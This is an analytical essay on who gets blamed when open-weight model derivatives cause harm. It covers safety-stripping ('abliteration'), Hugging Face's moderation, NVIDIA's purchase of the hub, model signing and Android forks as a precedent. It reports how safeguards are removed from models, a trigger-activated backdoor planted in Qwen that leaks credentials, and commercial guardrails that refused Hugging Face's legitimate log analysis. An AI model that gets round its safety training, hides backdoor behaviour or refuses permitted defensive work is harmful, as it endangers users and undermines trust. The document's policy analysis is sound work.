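Even when everyone knows which base model was used, they may disagree about who is responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody collectively.

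*Accountability in a Computerized Society*, a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, examines why blame is hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm involving computers. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. Programmers, the manufacturer and hospital staff all played a part. Under the account of blame she uses, a person is blameworthy if their conduct helped cause the harm and was faulty, for example because it was careless. When many people contribute, some may have caused the harm without obvious fault, while others were careless without clearly causing it.

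When someone strips the safety training from a model, different parties can similarly meet each of these conditions. The base developer supplied nearly all of the model's ability to do harm but may have taken reasonable care. The person who removed the safety training contributed much less to the model but removed it on purpose. A base developer that skipped the safety training, or trained on material it should have excluded, meets both conditions and has a much weaker defence.

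Nissenbaum also complained of "ownership without liability", where companies claim rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Moonshot's licence is an example, because the demand for a prominent credit comes straight after a paragraph disclaiming all liability. A disclaimer may protect a developer in court, but the developer's reputation can still suffer because the disclaimer doesn't bind newspapers or customers choosing a supplier.

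In 2023, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published a study of how people inside these supply chains see their duties, based on interviews with 27 AI engineers. Many of the engineers thought the questions in ethics guidelines were for somebody earlier or later in the chain to answer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports their finding that engineers take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere. The interviews do not show whom the public would blame, but they suggest that a base developer's staff may give little thought to a derivative's harms before release, when they could still do something about them.

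*No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of obstacles to AI accountability, treats gaps between organisations and lost traceability as separate problems. The Chai case supports this distinction.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company in the supply chain can plausibly blame another. It also warns that problems that began elsewhere in the chain can damage a company's reputation. A company can have a sound argument that it was not responsible and still lose customers, as BMW did after Volkswagen's fraud.

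### Experiments on blame that spreads

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tests whether people who read about one AI system's failure think worse of others. It reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about mistakes in government services. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get the same kind of decision wrong in Kentucky.

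Participants generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the person's, with average ratings of 5.32 and 4.84. Gaps were similar in size when a nationally representative sample and a group with technical backgrounds read about different mistakes. Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people assume that algorithms are alike. In a study of 403 people, the gap was 0.89 points, but only 0.19 among participants who also read that the algorithms, or the people, doing the work had little in common. If participants simply expected algorithms to be worse at the job, this information should not have narrowed the gap.

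This result suggests that companies can limit the damage by stressing the differences between models. Derivatives of one base model often share faults, though, so it can be reasonable to judge one by another. Chai's co-founder stressed the differences on EleutherAI's behalf, even though this shifted blame to his own company.

Another study, of 299 people, compared failures by algorithms, people and brands. Participants rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, against 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. If the same holds for open-weight models, a scandal should spread more easily between systems that people regard as the same kind of AI than between the companies that make them.

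In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human assistant. In some versions, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, and in others it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, were in general to act immorally. On a seven-point scale, the misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

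The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave badly. The AI's misconduct raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while a human's misconduct barely changed the rating for all humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Participants still thought humans more likely to behave badly than AIs.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers excluded about 18% of recruits, many because they could not correctly say whether the assistant was an AI. They also measured opinions immediately, so the effect may fade. More importantly, participants judged AI systems, not developers. Blame that spreads to every AI hurts careful and careless developers equally, so neither is rewarded for spending on safety.

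Other research suggests that people blame companies more than AI. Manoli and colleagues cite a study in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation when a decision caused harm, perhaps because people look for a human who can answer for it. They also cite evidence that people blame service robots less than the firms deploying them. If people blame the company offering an AI more than the AI itself, they will think of a derivative's deployer before its base developer. An experiment could test this by describing a harm done by a derivative, varying whether the product carried a "Built with" label, and asking participants whether they would still buy from the base developer.

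### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported tests it ran with Alice, an AI safety group, on models stripped of their safety training. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading poisonous gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper itself altered a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special equipment. The copy then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal poison.

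The Irish Times reprinted the report under the headline *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The headline named the two companies that had added the guardrails, but not the person who wrote the removal software, GitHub (where the software was available), or anyone who had published an altered model. It describes something that other people did to Meta's and Google's work, so it isn't an accusation, and the article says that AI companies had spent millions of dollars on such protections. But readers who remember only the headline will connect the incident with Meta and Google.

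Google replied that the removal of safeguards was a known technical challenge for all open models, and that it tested its own models rigorously before launch. If customers accept that all open models have this problem, they have no reason to prefer one open-weight developer to another, and Google has little to gain from doing better than its rivals.

Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses its models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. Meta could do this without making its safety training harder to remove, because it can release a model once it judges that even an altered version would not pose such a risk.

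GitHub, a site for sharing code, said it prohibited content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allowed code that could be used to develop malware, because such code had educational value and helped security researchers. The man who wrote the removal software was evidently not threatened by publicity that might worry Google. He spoke openly to the newspaper and said he had stripped a newer Google model within 90 minutes of its release.

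The article gave OpenAI some credit by mentioning that it had removed dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, as one approach to the problem. Kawin Ethayarajh, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, questioned this approach, saying that such models might be too "naive" to recognise malicious requests. Even so, press coverage like this is one way a base developer's reputation could benefit from a safety measure meant to outlast tampering.

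The test is weaker evidence about blame than a real scandal would be. The journalists chose which models to examine and altered one themselves, so they never had to trace harmful output back to a model, and they reported no victim. Alice gave its findings to the newspaper without first telling Meta, Google or GitHub, which left the companies less time to prepare a defence.

### Five cases compared

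| Case | Was the base model traceable? | Who took the blame? | Reported cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Yes, on the first day | Mostly Chai, with some misdirected at ChatGPT and very little at EleutherAI | No measured loss for either company | Chai added a crisis message and EleutherAI rewrote its model card |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Yes, because people shared Meta's own model | Meta | A hostile letter from two senators | Meta released Llama 2 more widely, with a safety-trained version |
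| ChatBIT, 2024 | Yes, though accounts differ on the version | Meta, and the Chinese researchers | Political embarrassment, with no reported loss of customers | Meta opened Llama to US defence users, probably as already planned |
| Stable Diffusion, from 2022 | Often, but less so for descendants of Pony and Illustrious | Mostly Civitai and the operators of undressing sites, with criticism of Stability AI | Civitai lost its card processor, and Stability AI lost users over its safer version | Civitai banned models of real people and Stability AI tightened its terms |
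| Financial Times test, 2026 | Yes, because the testers chose the models | Meta and Google in the headline | None reported | Neither company announced a change in its reply |

Fame is the best-supported explanation for why blame reaches the base developer. Neither EleutherAI's GPT-J nor Meta's LLaMA had safety training, and the press linked only GPT-J's derivative to a death, yet Meta received far more criticism than EleutherAI. Fame can also draw blame to the wrong company, as when newspapers blamed OpenAI's ChatGPT for the behavior of Chai's chatbot.

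The effect of wealth is hard to separate from that of fame because Meta and Google have both. Wealth probably attracts critics who want a company able to change things or pay for them. But it also makes blame less damaging, as Meta's advertising income did.

National security concerns made ChatBIT international news, even though the researchers had achieved only small gains on a minor model. These concerns are especially damaging politically for an American developer, since politicians can ask why the company is helping a rival.

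Critics regularly argue that a developer should have foreseen the harm, as the senators did about the leak and Kamachee and colleagues did about sexual images. But EleutherAI could also have foreseen that some people using its model would be suicidal, and hardly anyone held that against it. Foreseeability seems to give people a reason to condemn a company they are already paying attention to, and to do less to draw their attention to it.

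Blame also depends on whether an identifiable company was more directly involved in the harm than the original developer. Chai, Civitai and the undressing sites ran services that journalists and lawyers could pursue. The people who leaked LLaMA were anonymous, and ChatBIT's makers were beyond the reach of American politicians, so critics turned to Meta. If this pattern holds more widely, base developers will receive the most blame for deliberate misuse by people nobody can reach, which ordinary safety training does least to prevent.

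Five cases, three of them involving Meta, cannot establish any of this firmly. They are also a selected sample, because reporters write about derivatives when a famous name is involved or a victim's family is willing to talk, and when a product's base model is hidden, any harm is attributed to the deployer alone. The cases therefore probably overstate how often blame reaches a base developer. They may also miss losses that never make the news, such as a bank quietly choosing another supplier. Researchers could get a better estimate by identifying the base model behind every chatbot incident in a public catalogue, whether or not the press had named it, although such catalogues also rely heavily on press reports.

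## How model hubs affect who answers for a derivative

When people used Civitai to share adapters that copied real women's faces, journalists blamed the site more than the companies whose models the adapters modified. A model hub can therefore draw blame that might otherwise fall on a base developer. The hub also affects how easily outsiders can trace a derivative. It can delete its copy of a derivative, while the base developer can only ask it to.

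Hugging Face is the most important model hub. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site and that it holds over three million models.

### What a hub does with a derivative

Whoever uploads a model to Hugging Face writes its page and can name the model it was made from in a field called "base_model". According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the page then displays the base model, and visitors can search for everything made from it. The site works out whether the new model is an adapter, a merge, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned version, unless the uploader specifies the type. Researchers have used such records to draw family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers 1.86 million models, found that derivatives tend to resemble their relatives.

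The records are reliable only if uploaders fill them in honestly and completely. A company that wants to hide its base model can leave the base-model field blank. But people who strip out safety training usually put the base model's name, such as GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 or DeepSeek V4.1, in the titles of their uploads, because downloaders can infer from a famous base model how capable the altered version is. The derivatives most likely to embarrass a base developer can therefore be the easiest to trace.

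A hub also affects how many people find a model and how easily they can get it. It can make visitors accept conditions before they download the file, or it can delete the file. Hugging Face users can also run models in the cloud and let other people try them, through a feature called Spaces. There the site has some of the control a closed developer has, because it could require filters on what the models produce.

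### When a middleman has reason to check quality

Economists have studied when a middleman will check the goods it handles. Gary Biglaiser's *Middlemen as Experts* (1993) considers markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. A used-car dealer, for example, handles far more cars than any driver buys, so the dealer has more reason to learn to spot a bad one. A dealer who expects to stay in business also has more to lose by lying.

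Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with no competitors may reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard, because it can collect much of the value of certification without telling buyers more. Competition between certifiers can lead to fuller disclosure.

A hub differs from the dealer because it does not buy the models it distributes, so it loses no money on a bad one. Each upload costs it little and makes the site slightly more useful. Developers upload where the users are, and users go where the models are, so a hub has good reason to prefer volume. If it considers only its own interests, it will check a group of models if:

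loss to the hub that checking would prevent > cost of checking + value of the uploads and users that checking drives away

The cost of checking is a weak excuse for a hub to leave up models that are openly tagged as having had their safeguards removed. If a careful review cost $20 a model, an invented figure, reviewing all three million models on Hugging Face would cost $60 million, but reviewing only the 6,500 with such tags would cost $130,000. A hub that leaves those models up more likely fears losing users or believes that the models are legitimate.

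The theory also explains which faults a hub will look for, since certification is profitable when quality is hidden and buyers want to know it. A person who downloads an "uncensored" model knows what it is and wants it for that reason. The people it might harm usually never visit the hub, so neither the downloader nor the uploader has any reason to pay for their protection.

Hugging Face arranged for the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Malware would hurt the site's own users, including the companies it wants as customers.

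Hugging Face has done much less where the victims are outsiders. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes an audit by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The auditors gave the nine most popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version, and seven complied. They then set up a decoy Space that collected requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, and 73% were sexual, although nothing marked it as an adult tool. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited had any moderation of the output. These tools ran as part of Hugging Face's own service, so the company could have acted on them.

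### Hugging Face's rules

In an early case from June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, uploaded the weights of a model called GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had made it by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist abuse, and had used it to post thousands of messages on the same board. Hugging Face at first left the model up with some limits, then blocked access to it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher's decision to deploy the model.

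GPT-J was the base model for both GPT-4chan and the Chai chatbot, which became notorious nine months later. In both cases, critics focused on whoever had modified the model. Hugging Face could cut off access to GPT-4chan, but EleutherAI, which developed GPT-J, could not.

A year after GPT-4chan, Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the core value of the site's rules, both for what users see and for how content represents people. The company said it would intervene in disputes between users and uploaders "only when necessary". Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature that let users flag models they thought broke the rules. Both choices leave much of the moderation to volunteers, which suits a site with few staff and millions of uploads.

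Hugging Face's current policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or suspend the account behind it. It can also "unrank" content, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026), which presumably means making it less prominent on the site.

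In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns about models that Australians had used to make child sexual exploitation material. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make such material or pro-terror content. According to eSafety, the rule covers all account holders, and Hugging Face must enforce it whenever it learns of a breach. If it fails to, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

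The new duty gives the hub a direct reason to act. eSafety also described hosting platforms as "gatekeepers", comparing them to app stores. But the duty does not specifically address hacking or ordinary safety training, so it gives Hugging Face no clear reason to remove most safety-stripped derivatives.

### How Hugging Face applied them in 2026

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it largely stops refusing requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July, but included models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two counts do not measure growth between May and July. Either count is about 0.2% of the models on the site.

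Hugging Face's policy does not clearly prohibit models whose safeguards have been removed. Such a model will write malicious code if asked, but so will some unaltered models, and its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title described it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". The title stated a purpose, so the removal looks like a simple application of the word "designed" in the policy.

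But Stokel-Walker found that the company had applied the rule inconsistently. In November the same uploader still had several other models on the site, including another abliterated GLM-5.3, whose files visitors could get by accepting conditions. A different uploader offered a derivative of GLM-5.3 described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a person types. Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker was writing for, asked the company why it had removed one such model and not others, but the company did not answer.

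Hugging Face treated sexual deepfakes similarly. In June, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified one user with more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. The adapters plainly broke the rules on consent. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations the previous year, but many others remained, and most of the users Transformer had identified still appeared to have accounts.

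An older case suggests that who might object to a model also affects whether a hub removes it. While Joe Biden was president, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, including one that a co-founder took down, citing rules on impersonation. It left up similar models of Biden's voice. China had banned Hugging Face, which called the ban regrettable. The timing doesn't prove that the company was trying to please the Chinese government, but its stated reasons applied equally to the Biden models.

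Hugging Face has better reasons to be cautious about removing models than fear of losing uploads. Police and security researchers use models without safeguards to simulate attacks. Hugging Face itself needed a model that would not refuse after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The guardrails of leading commercial models blocked its requests for help analysing the logs, so it used Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). These uses are a reason not to remove every model that refuses fewer requests, but they hardly justify hosting one that its makers advertise for writing ransomware.

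Because the hub removes models inconsistently, a base developer such as Z.AI cannot count on the hub to delete the worst derivatives of its model. Each derivative that stays up carries the original model's name.

### NVIDIA's purchase

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia is spending $12.9bn on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face was therefore still independent at the time of its removals and omissions in autumn 2026.

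NVIDIA has much more to lose from a scandal than the people who upload derivatives, and it sells to governments and large companies that care about a supplier's reputation. It also has a political reason to keep Hugging Face respectable. Both companies signed the July letter against broad restrictions on open weights, and a disaster involving a model from the site would weaken their case. Huang offered NVIDIA's help with improving the site's safety and its evaluation of models.

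NVIDIA has also published more than 500 models of its own on Hugging Face. If somebody removed the safety training from one of them and shared the result there, critics could blame NVIDIA both as the model's developer and as the site's owner. That gives NVIDIA more reason to act, but it would probably delete the derivative, because that costs far less than training a model whose safeguards are harder to remove.

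NVIDIA also has reasons not to remove safety-stripped models. It makes its money from computing hardware, and these models need as much computing power as any other. Huang promised that the site would continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder" and would not require NVIDIA's chips. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) expected rivals and antitrust authorities to be wary anyway. If NVIDIA removed derivatives of its competitors' models, those competitors could accuse it of abusing its position, even if it had good reasons.

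NVIDIA will most likely enforce clear rules more consistently, especially on malware and illegal sexual images, where few customers or regulators would object. It has less reason to prohibit safety-stripped models in general. The press will probably keep asking questions, though. Stokel-Walker was already treating the purchase as a reason for closer scrutiny months before NVIDIA could take control.

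### Proving where a model came from

Many companies care more about whether a model file is genuine than about the model's politics. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, published in October 2026, advises them to "establish provenance before behavior", Help Net Security reported. This means confirming that they have the file the developer published before testing how the model behaves.

Tests show only how a model responds to the questions that testers think of. Help Net Security reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. The altered model disclosed a project's passwords and keys when its input contained a particular trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

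Cryptographic signing makes it possible to check whether a copy of a model has been altered. The developer uses a formula to compute a short fingerprint of the file, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint from their own copy and use the developer's public key to check that it matches the signed one. The fingerprints won't match if even one number in the weights has changed. Under the guidance, companies should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

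Signing model files would help a base developer disown files it did not publish. If a tampered copy of Qwen circulated under Alibaba's name and leaked a customer's passwords, Alibaba could show that the file failed the signature check. In research on how blame spreads between algorithms, people generalised less from one system's failure when they learned that the systems had little in common. A failed check would be unusually strong evidence that the tampered copy differed from the model Alibaba published.

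Signing model weights would help much less with derivatives that nobody mistakes for the original. If a version of GLM-5.3 is labeled "uncensored", the public already knows that somebody changed it and learns nothing new from a failed signature check. A signature also doesn't show which model a derivative came from unless the derivative's maker signs a statement naming the parent, which a company hiding its base model would not do.

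An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the base model's file still passes a check for alterations even when the adapter makes the combined product dangerous. A compressed model fails the same check even if it behaves almost identically to the original. Companies would need signatures on every component, including adapters, to know what they were running.

If a base developer signs its model file, customers could more confidently hold the developer responsible for faults in the genuine version, which would strengthen its reason to train that version well. The developer could also more easily deny responsibility for altered versions, so it would have less to gain from safety training that survives alteration.

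### Whether removing models works

The case for policing derivatives at the hub is that a few sites distribute most of them. A hub can act after release, when the base developer no longer can, and it can delete one model without restricting legitimate users of the original. Removing a derivative may also keep it from people who would download a modified model but never learn to make one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that mass distribution was a different matter.

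The argument against relying on hubs to remove models is that the models turn up elsewhere. 404 Media reported that Civitai's users began organising on the chat service Discord to save copies before the site announced its ban on models of real people. Hugging Face then had the same models to remove. Customers do not need a hub if a company runs the altered model for them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a service that answers questions through a web page or an API, using open-weight models without their guardrails. The service offered customers optional moderation tools but had not set up robust identity checks.

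Makers of altered models are also planning for takedowns. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites such as Hugging Face removed the models people make with it. If Hugging Face deleted every abliterated model, anyone with Heretic and a copy of the base model could make another with only two lines of instructions.

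Deleting a derivative from a hub works better when the derivative is hard to recreate. An adapter that copies a particular woman's face takes photographs, time and some skill to make, so deleting it should deter many casual users. The apparent fall in such models after Civitai's ban is consistent with this, although researchers counted them differently before and after. Removing a language model's safeguards takes almost no skill, so deleting the result achieves less. It would still stop people who search a popular site and download what they find, but the base developer could not rely on it to prevent a determined person from causing a scandal.

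A hub could do more for a careful base developer by testing derivatives and publishing the results. If each model's page showed how often the derivative still refused dangerous requests, companies could compare how well each developer's safety training survived ordinary fine-tuning, and developers whose training held up better could win customers. Huang mentioned better model evaluation in his announcement but did not promise anything this specific.

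## Android and its modified versions as a precedent

Google publishes the code of its phone software, Android, for anyone to alter, but it kept much more control over the altered versions than the developer of an open-weight model has over modified versions of that model. If a phone maker sold phones that departed from Google's standard, Google withheld products that the maker badly wanted. European judges found one part of this arrangement unlawful. Even with all of it in place, Google could not get many makers to keep their phones up to date.

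### How Google held phone makers to one standard

In 2005 Google bought the company that originally developed Android. By July 2018 Android ran on about 80% of the world's smartphones and tablets, according to a European Commission estimate in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026). Google publishes the source code of each new version, and anyone can change that code and install the result without paying. An altered version is called a fork. Some forks meet Google's compatibility standard. Google tried to keep those that don't, such as Amazon's Fire OS, off the market.

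The standard consists of a long technical document listing what a device must do and a free set of tests that detects major failures, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Appendix E* (2022). The requirements include a minimum screen size, a microphone and basic security features. The standard is meant to let an app written once run on every Android phone.

Nobody has to pass the tests to use the free code. Google secured compliance through products it did not give away, above all the Play Store, where most people get their apps. A maker that wanted the Play Store first had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, promising that every device it sold with Android or a fork would meet the standard, even devices without Google apps. Only then could it sign a second agreement licensing Google's apps, which it had to take as a set. Vezzoso (2018) explains in *Android and Forking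 Restrictions* that a maker that sold a single model running an incompatible fork would lose Google's apps on all its phones.

Google also put more of what apps need outside Android's open-source code. In 2012 it introduced Google Play Services, which provides apps with functions such as location and notifications. Google told the CMA that, as of April 2022, between 70% and 80% of the apps in the Play Store used at least one of these functions. Many popular apps may therefore work badly on a fork, regardless of which agreements its maker has signed.

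Google also pays phone makers. The CMA's 2025 *Appendix C* describes how makers in the UK pay a fee per device for Google's apps but receive payments for promoting its search engine and browser, often including a share of its advertising revenue. In 2024, the five makers behind about 75% of Android smartphones in the UK each received much more from Google than they paid it.

Google was willing to use these powers. In 2012 Acer was about to launch a phone running Aliyun, a fork developed by Alibaba, but cancelled after Google made clear that it would end its Android cooperation with Acer. When Amazon looked for companies to build Fire OS devices, six of the largest makers refused and told Amazon that they feared a clear breach of their agreements with Google.

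### Google's case against incompatible versions

Google told the CMA that if Android split into versions that ran apps differently, which it calls fragmentation, developers would have to write each app several times and customers would find that apps failed on their phones. It cited Symbian, a rival system with an estimated 73% of the market in 2007 that had almost disappeared by 2013. Google attributed the collapse to the owners' failure to set a single standard for apps. But Symbian was also losing to better products after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 and Google launched Android a year later, which weakens the comparison.

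Google also argued that its agreements prevent "damage to the Android brand", because the whole ecosystem suffers when apps malfunction on incompatible devices. A customer whose cheap phone keeps crashing may decide that Android phones are bad. Economists call this problem free-riding on a shared name, and Google has invested more in the name than any other company that uses it.

Surveys support only part of the case. BGR's *87% of Android developers think fragmentation is a problem, survey finds* reported on a survey by the investment firm Baird, from when most Android phones ran version 2.1 or 2.2. Of the developers surveyed, 57% thought the problem was "huge" or "meaningful" and about 30% thought it was smaller. But BGR took them to be unhappy that several official versions of Android were in use at once. Vezzoso calls this "soft" fragmentation, which happens when phone makers are slow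 to adopt Google's latest release, and distinguishes it from the "hard" fragmentation that forks cause. The anti-fragmentation agreements targeted forks, so complaints about soft fragmentation don't support them.

The figure Google emphasized most was that 89% of respondents to the Commission's own market survey had confirmed that Android competes with the iPhone. Google's chief executive, Pichai, cited it in *Android has created more choice, not less*, his response to the Commission's 2018 decision. The figure is relevant to how much power Google has over phone makers, but not to whether forks damage Android's name.

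Tim Bray, an engineer working on Android at Google, complained in 2010 that everybody defined fragmentation differently and called it "a story you tell to frighten junior developers".

### The European judgments

In 2013 FairSearch, an association of technology companies that then included Microsoft and Oracle, complained about Android to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. On 18 July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing a dominant position, meaning market power great enough that the law limits how a company may use it. Much of the case concerned Google's requirement that device makers install its search app and Chrome browser.

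The European Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on phones that carried its apps. It objected to the anti-fragmentation agreements because phone makers also had to promise compatibility on phones without those apps, which left almost no large company to sell phones running incompatible forks.

Google appealed to the EU's General Court, which ruled in September 2022. The judges struck out a finding about payments for making Google's search app the only one installed across a range of devices and cut the fine to €4.125 billion, but they upheld the finding on forks. *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android* (Levy, Mostyn and colleagues, 2022), written by some of Google's lawyers, summarises the company's defence that, as "steward" of Android, it had to protect the whole system from the fragmentation that open-source licences make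 more likely.

The judges rejected each part of that defence. They found that compatibility among phones with Google's apps was irrelevant, because the Commission had never challenged Google's rules for those phones. They also saw no threat to Android's survival, given how strongly it had grown. Google replied that Android had grown while the agreements were in force, so its growth could not show that the agreements were unnecessary. That logic is sound, but a dominant company has to prove its own justification, and Symbian's decline was weak evidence of what would have happened to Android without the agreements.

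The Commission had suggested that Google could protect its reputation by reserving the names "Google" and "Android" for compatible devices, so that nobody would mistake a fork for the original. Google said this would not be enough. The General Court found that Google had offered no detailed evidence for this claim, and that such measures "would certainly have been less restrictive of competition" than shutting forks out. The agreements were therefore disproportionate to their aim.

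Google also wanted to stop others from profiting from technology it had paid for. The judges answered that such profit was inherent in Google's choice to publish the source code. A company that publishes a model's weights could expect much the same answer if it complained that fine-tuners were profiting from its work.

On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Google Android* (2026), the General Court was entitled to reject Google's justifications. The judgment was narrower than that suggests. The Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law, and it declared this part of Google's appeal inadmissible because Google was really disputing the facts. It did not decide whether protecting a reputation could ever justify such an agreement, so another company with better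 evidence could still argue that it does.

Google had already changed its terms. In the UK and the European Economic Area, makers may now sell incompatible forks alongside ordinary Android phones, but they cannot call them Android or install Google's apps on them. The change does not seem to have helped forks much. The CMA reported in 2022 that the Play Store still accounted for at least 90% of app downloads, even including Fire OS and Huawei devices. This fits Google's claim that forks failed mainly because they lacked its apps. It also suggests that Google could have protected Android's name nearly as well without the part of the agreements the judges condemned.

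### Late updates, and who was blamed for them

An unsafe derivative of an open-weight model is more like a phone that never receives its security fixes than a phone that cannot run an app. The company that wrote the phone's software has a fixed version ready, but its customers depend on another company to install it.

Google told the CMA that makers are responsible for upgrading their devices to new versions of Android and that many do so late or never. Google has an interest in blaming the makers, but it was also admitting that its own influence is limited. Each version of Android has its own compatibility tests, so a phone can pass the tests for its version when it goes on sale and then fall years behind.

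OpenSignal, a company that studies mobile networks, counted 24,093 distinct Android models in 2015, and more than 1,000 makers that had not appeared in its first survey three years before (Fortune, 2015). This variety helps explain why updating every phone is hard, but the figures don't show how long owners waited for a security fix, which makers were slowest, or how often criminals took advantage of the delay.

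Google responded by relying less on phone makers. It updates Google Play Services directly through the Play Store, which lets it deliver some security fixes itself and lets apps use recent functions even on phones with an old version of Android. Updates to the rest of the operating system still depend on the maker. A base developer has no similar way to update the copies of its weights that other people run.

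There is little good evidence on whom people blamed. PhoneArena's *Beautiful charts highlight the diversity and troubles of the Android ecosystem* claimed that the vast majority of users neither knew nor cared which version they had, because their apps still worked. That was a journalist's opinion, though a believable one. Android Authority's *Google isn’t ruining Android, apps are* mostly blamed developers for badly designed apps, but added that Google had not pushed them hard enough. It argued that Apple has much tighter control and uses it. The press can blame a company for more of other people's failures when the company appears to have more control.

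Google may lose customers who don't blame it for their phone's problems. AppleMagazine's *Android Users Migrate To iPhones Primarily Due to Device Issues, Survey Reveals* describes a US survey by Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, which found that trouble with their old phone was the main reason people gave for leaving Android for the iPhone. Google lost these users even if the phone's maker was at fault. The finding doesn't show whom they held responsible, and the trouble could have been a failing battery as easily as a missing update. A more useful study would follow owners of phones that their makers had neglected and count how many moved to another Android maker and how many left Android, since only the second group would show damage to the shared Android name.

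### What an open-weight developer could copy

Google's strongest advantage over phone makers was the Play Store, which they could not do without. Fine-tuners need nothing more from the base developer once they have the weights. Phone makers included the Play Store in their product, whereas the base developer's own chatbot usually competes with the fine-tuner's.

A base developer could offer technical support, cheap hosting or early access to its next model only to fine-tuners whose derivatives passed a safety test, much as Z.AI let only vetted partners try GLM-5.3 early. These offers would appeal to established businesses, but not to somebody who strips out a model's safety training and uploads the result under a pseudonym.

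Google also allows only compatible devices to use the Android name, which rewards manufacturers for meeting its standard. Llama's licence, by contrast, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" in its name, whether or not the safety training survives. Meta could instead reserve the name for derivatives that pass a safety test. Careful companies would then have a reason to take the test, and customers could recognise them by the name.

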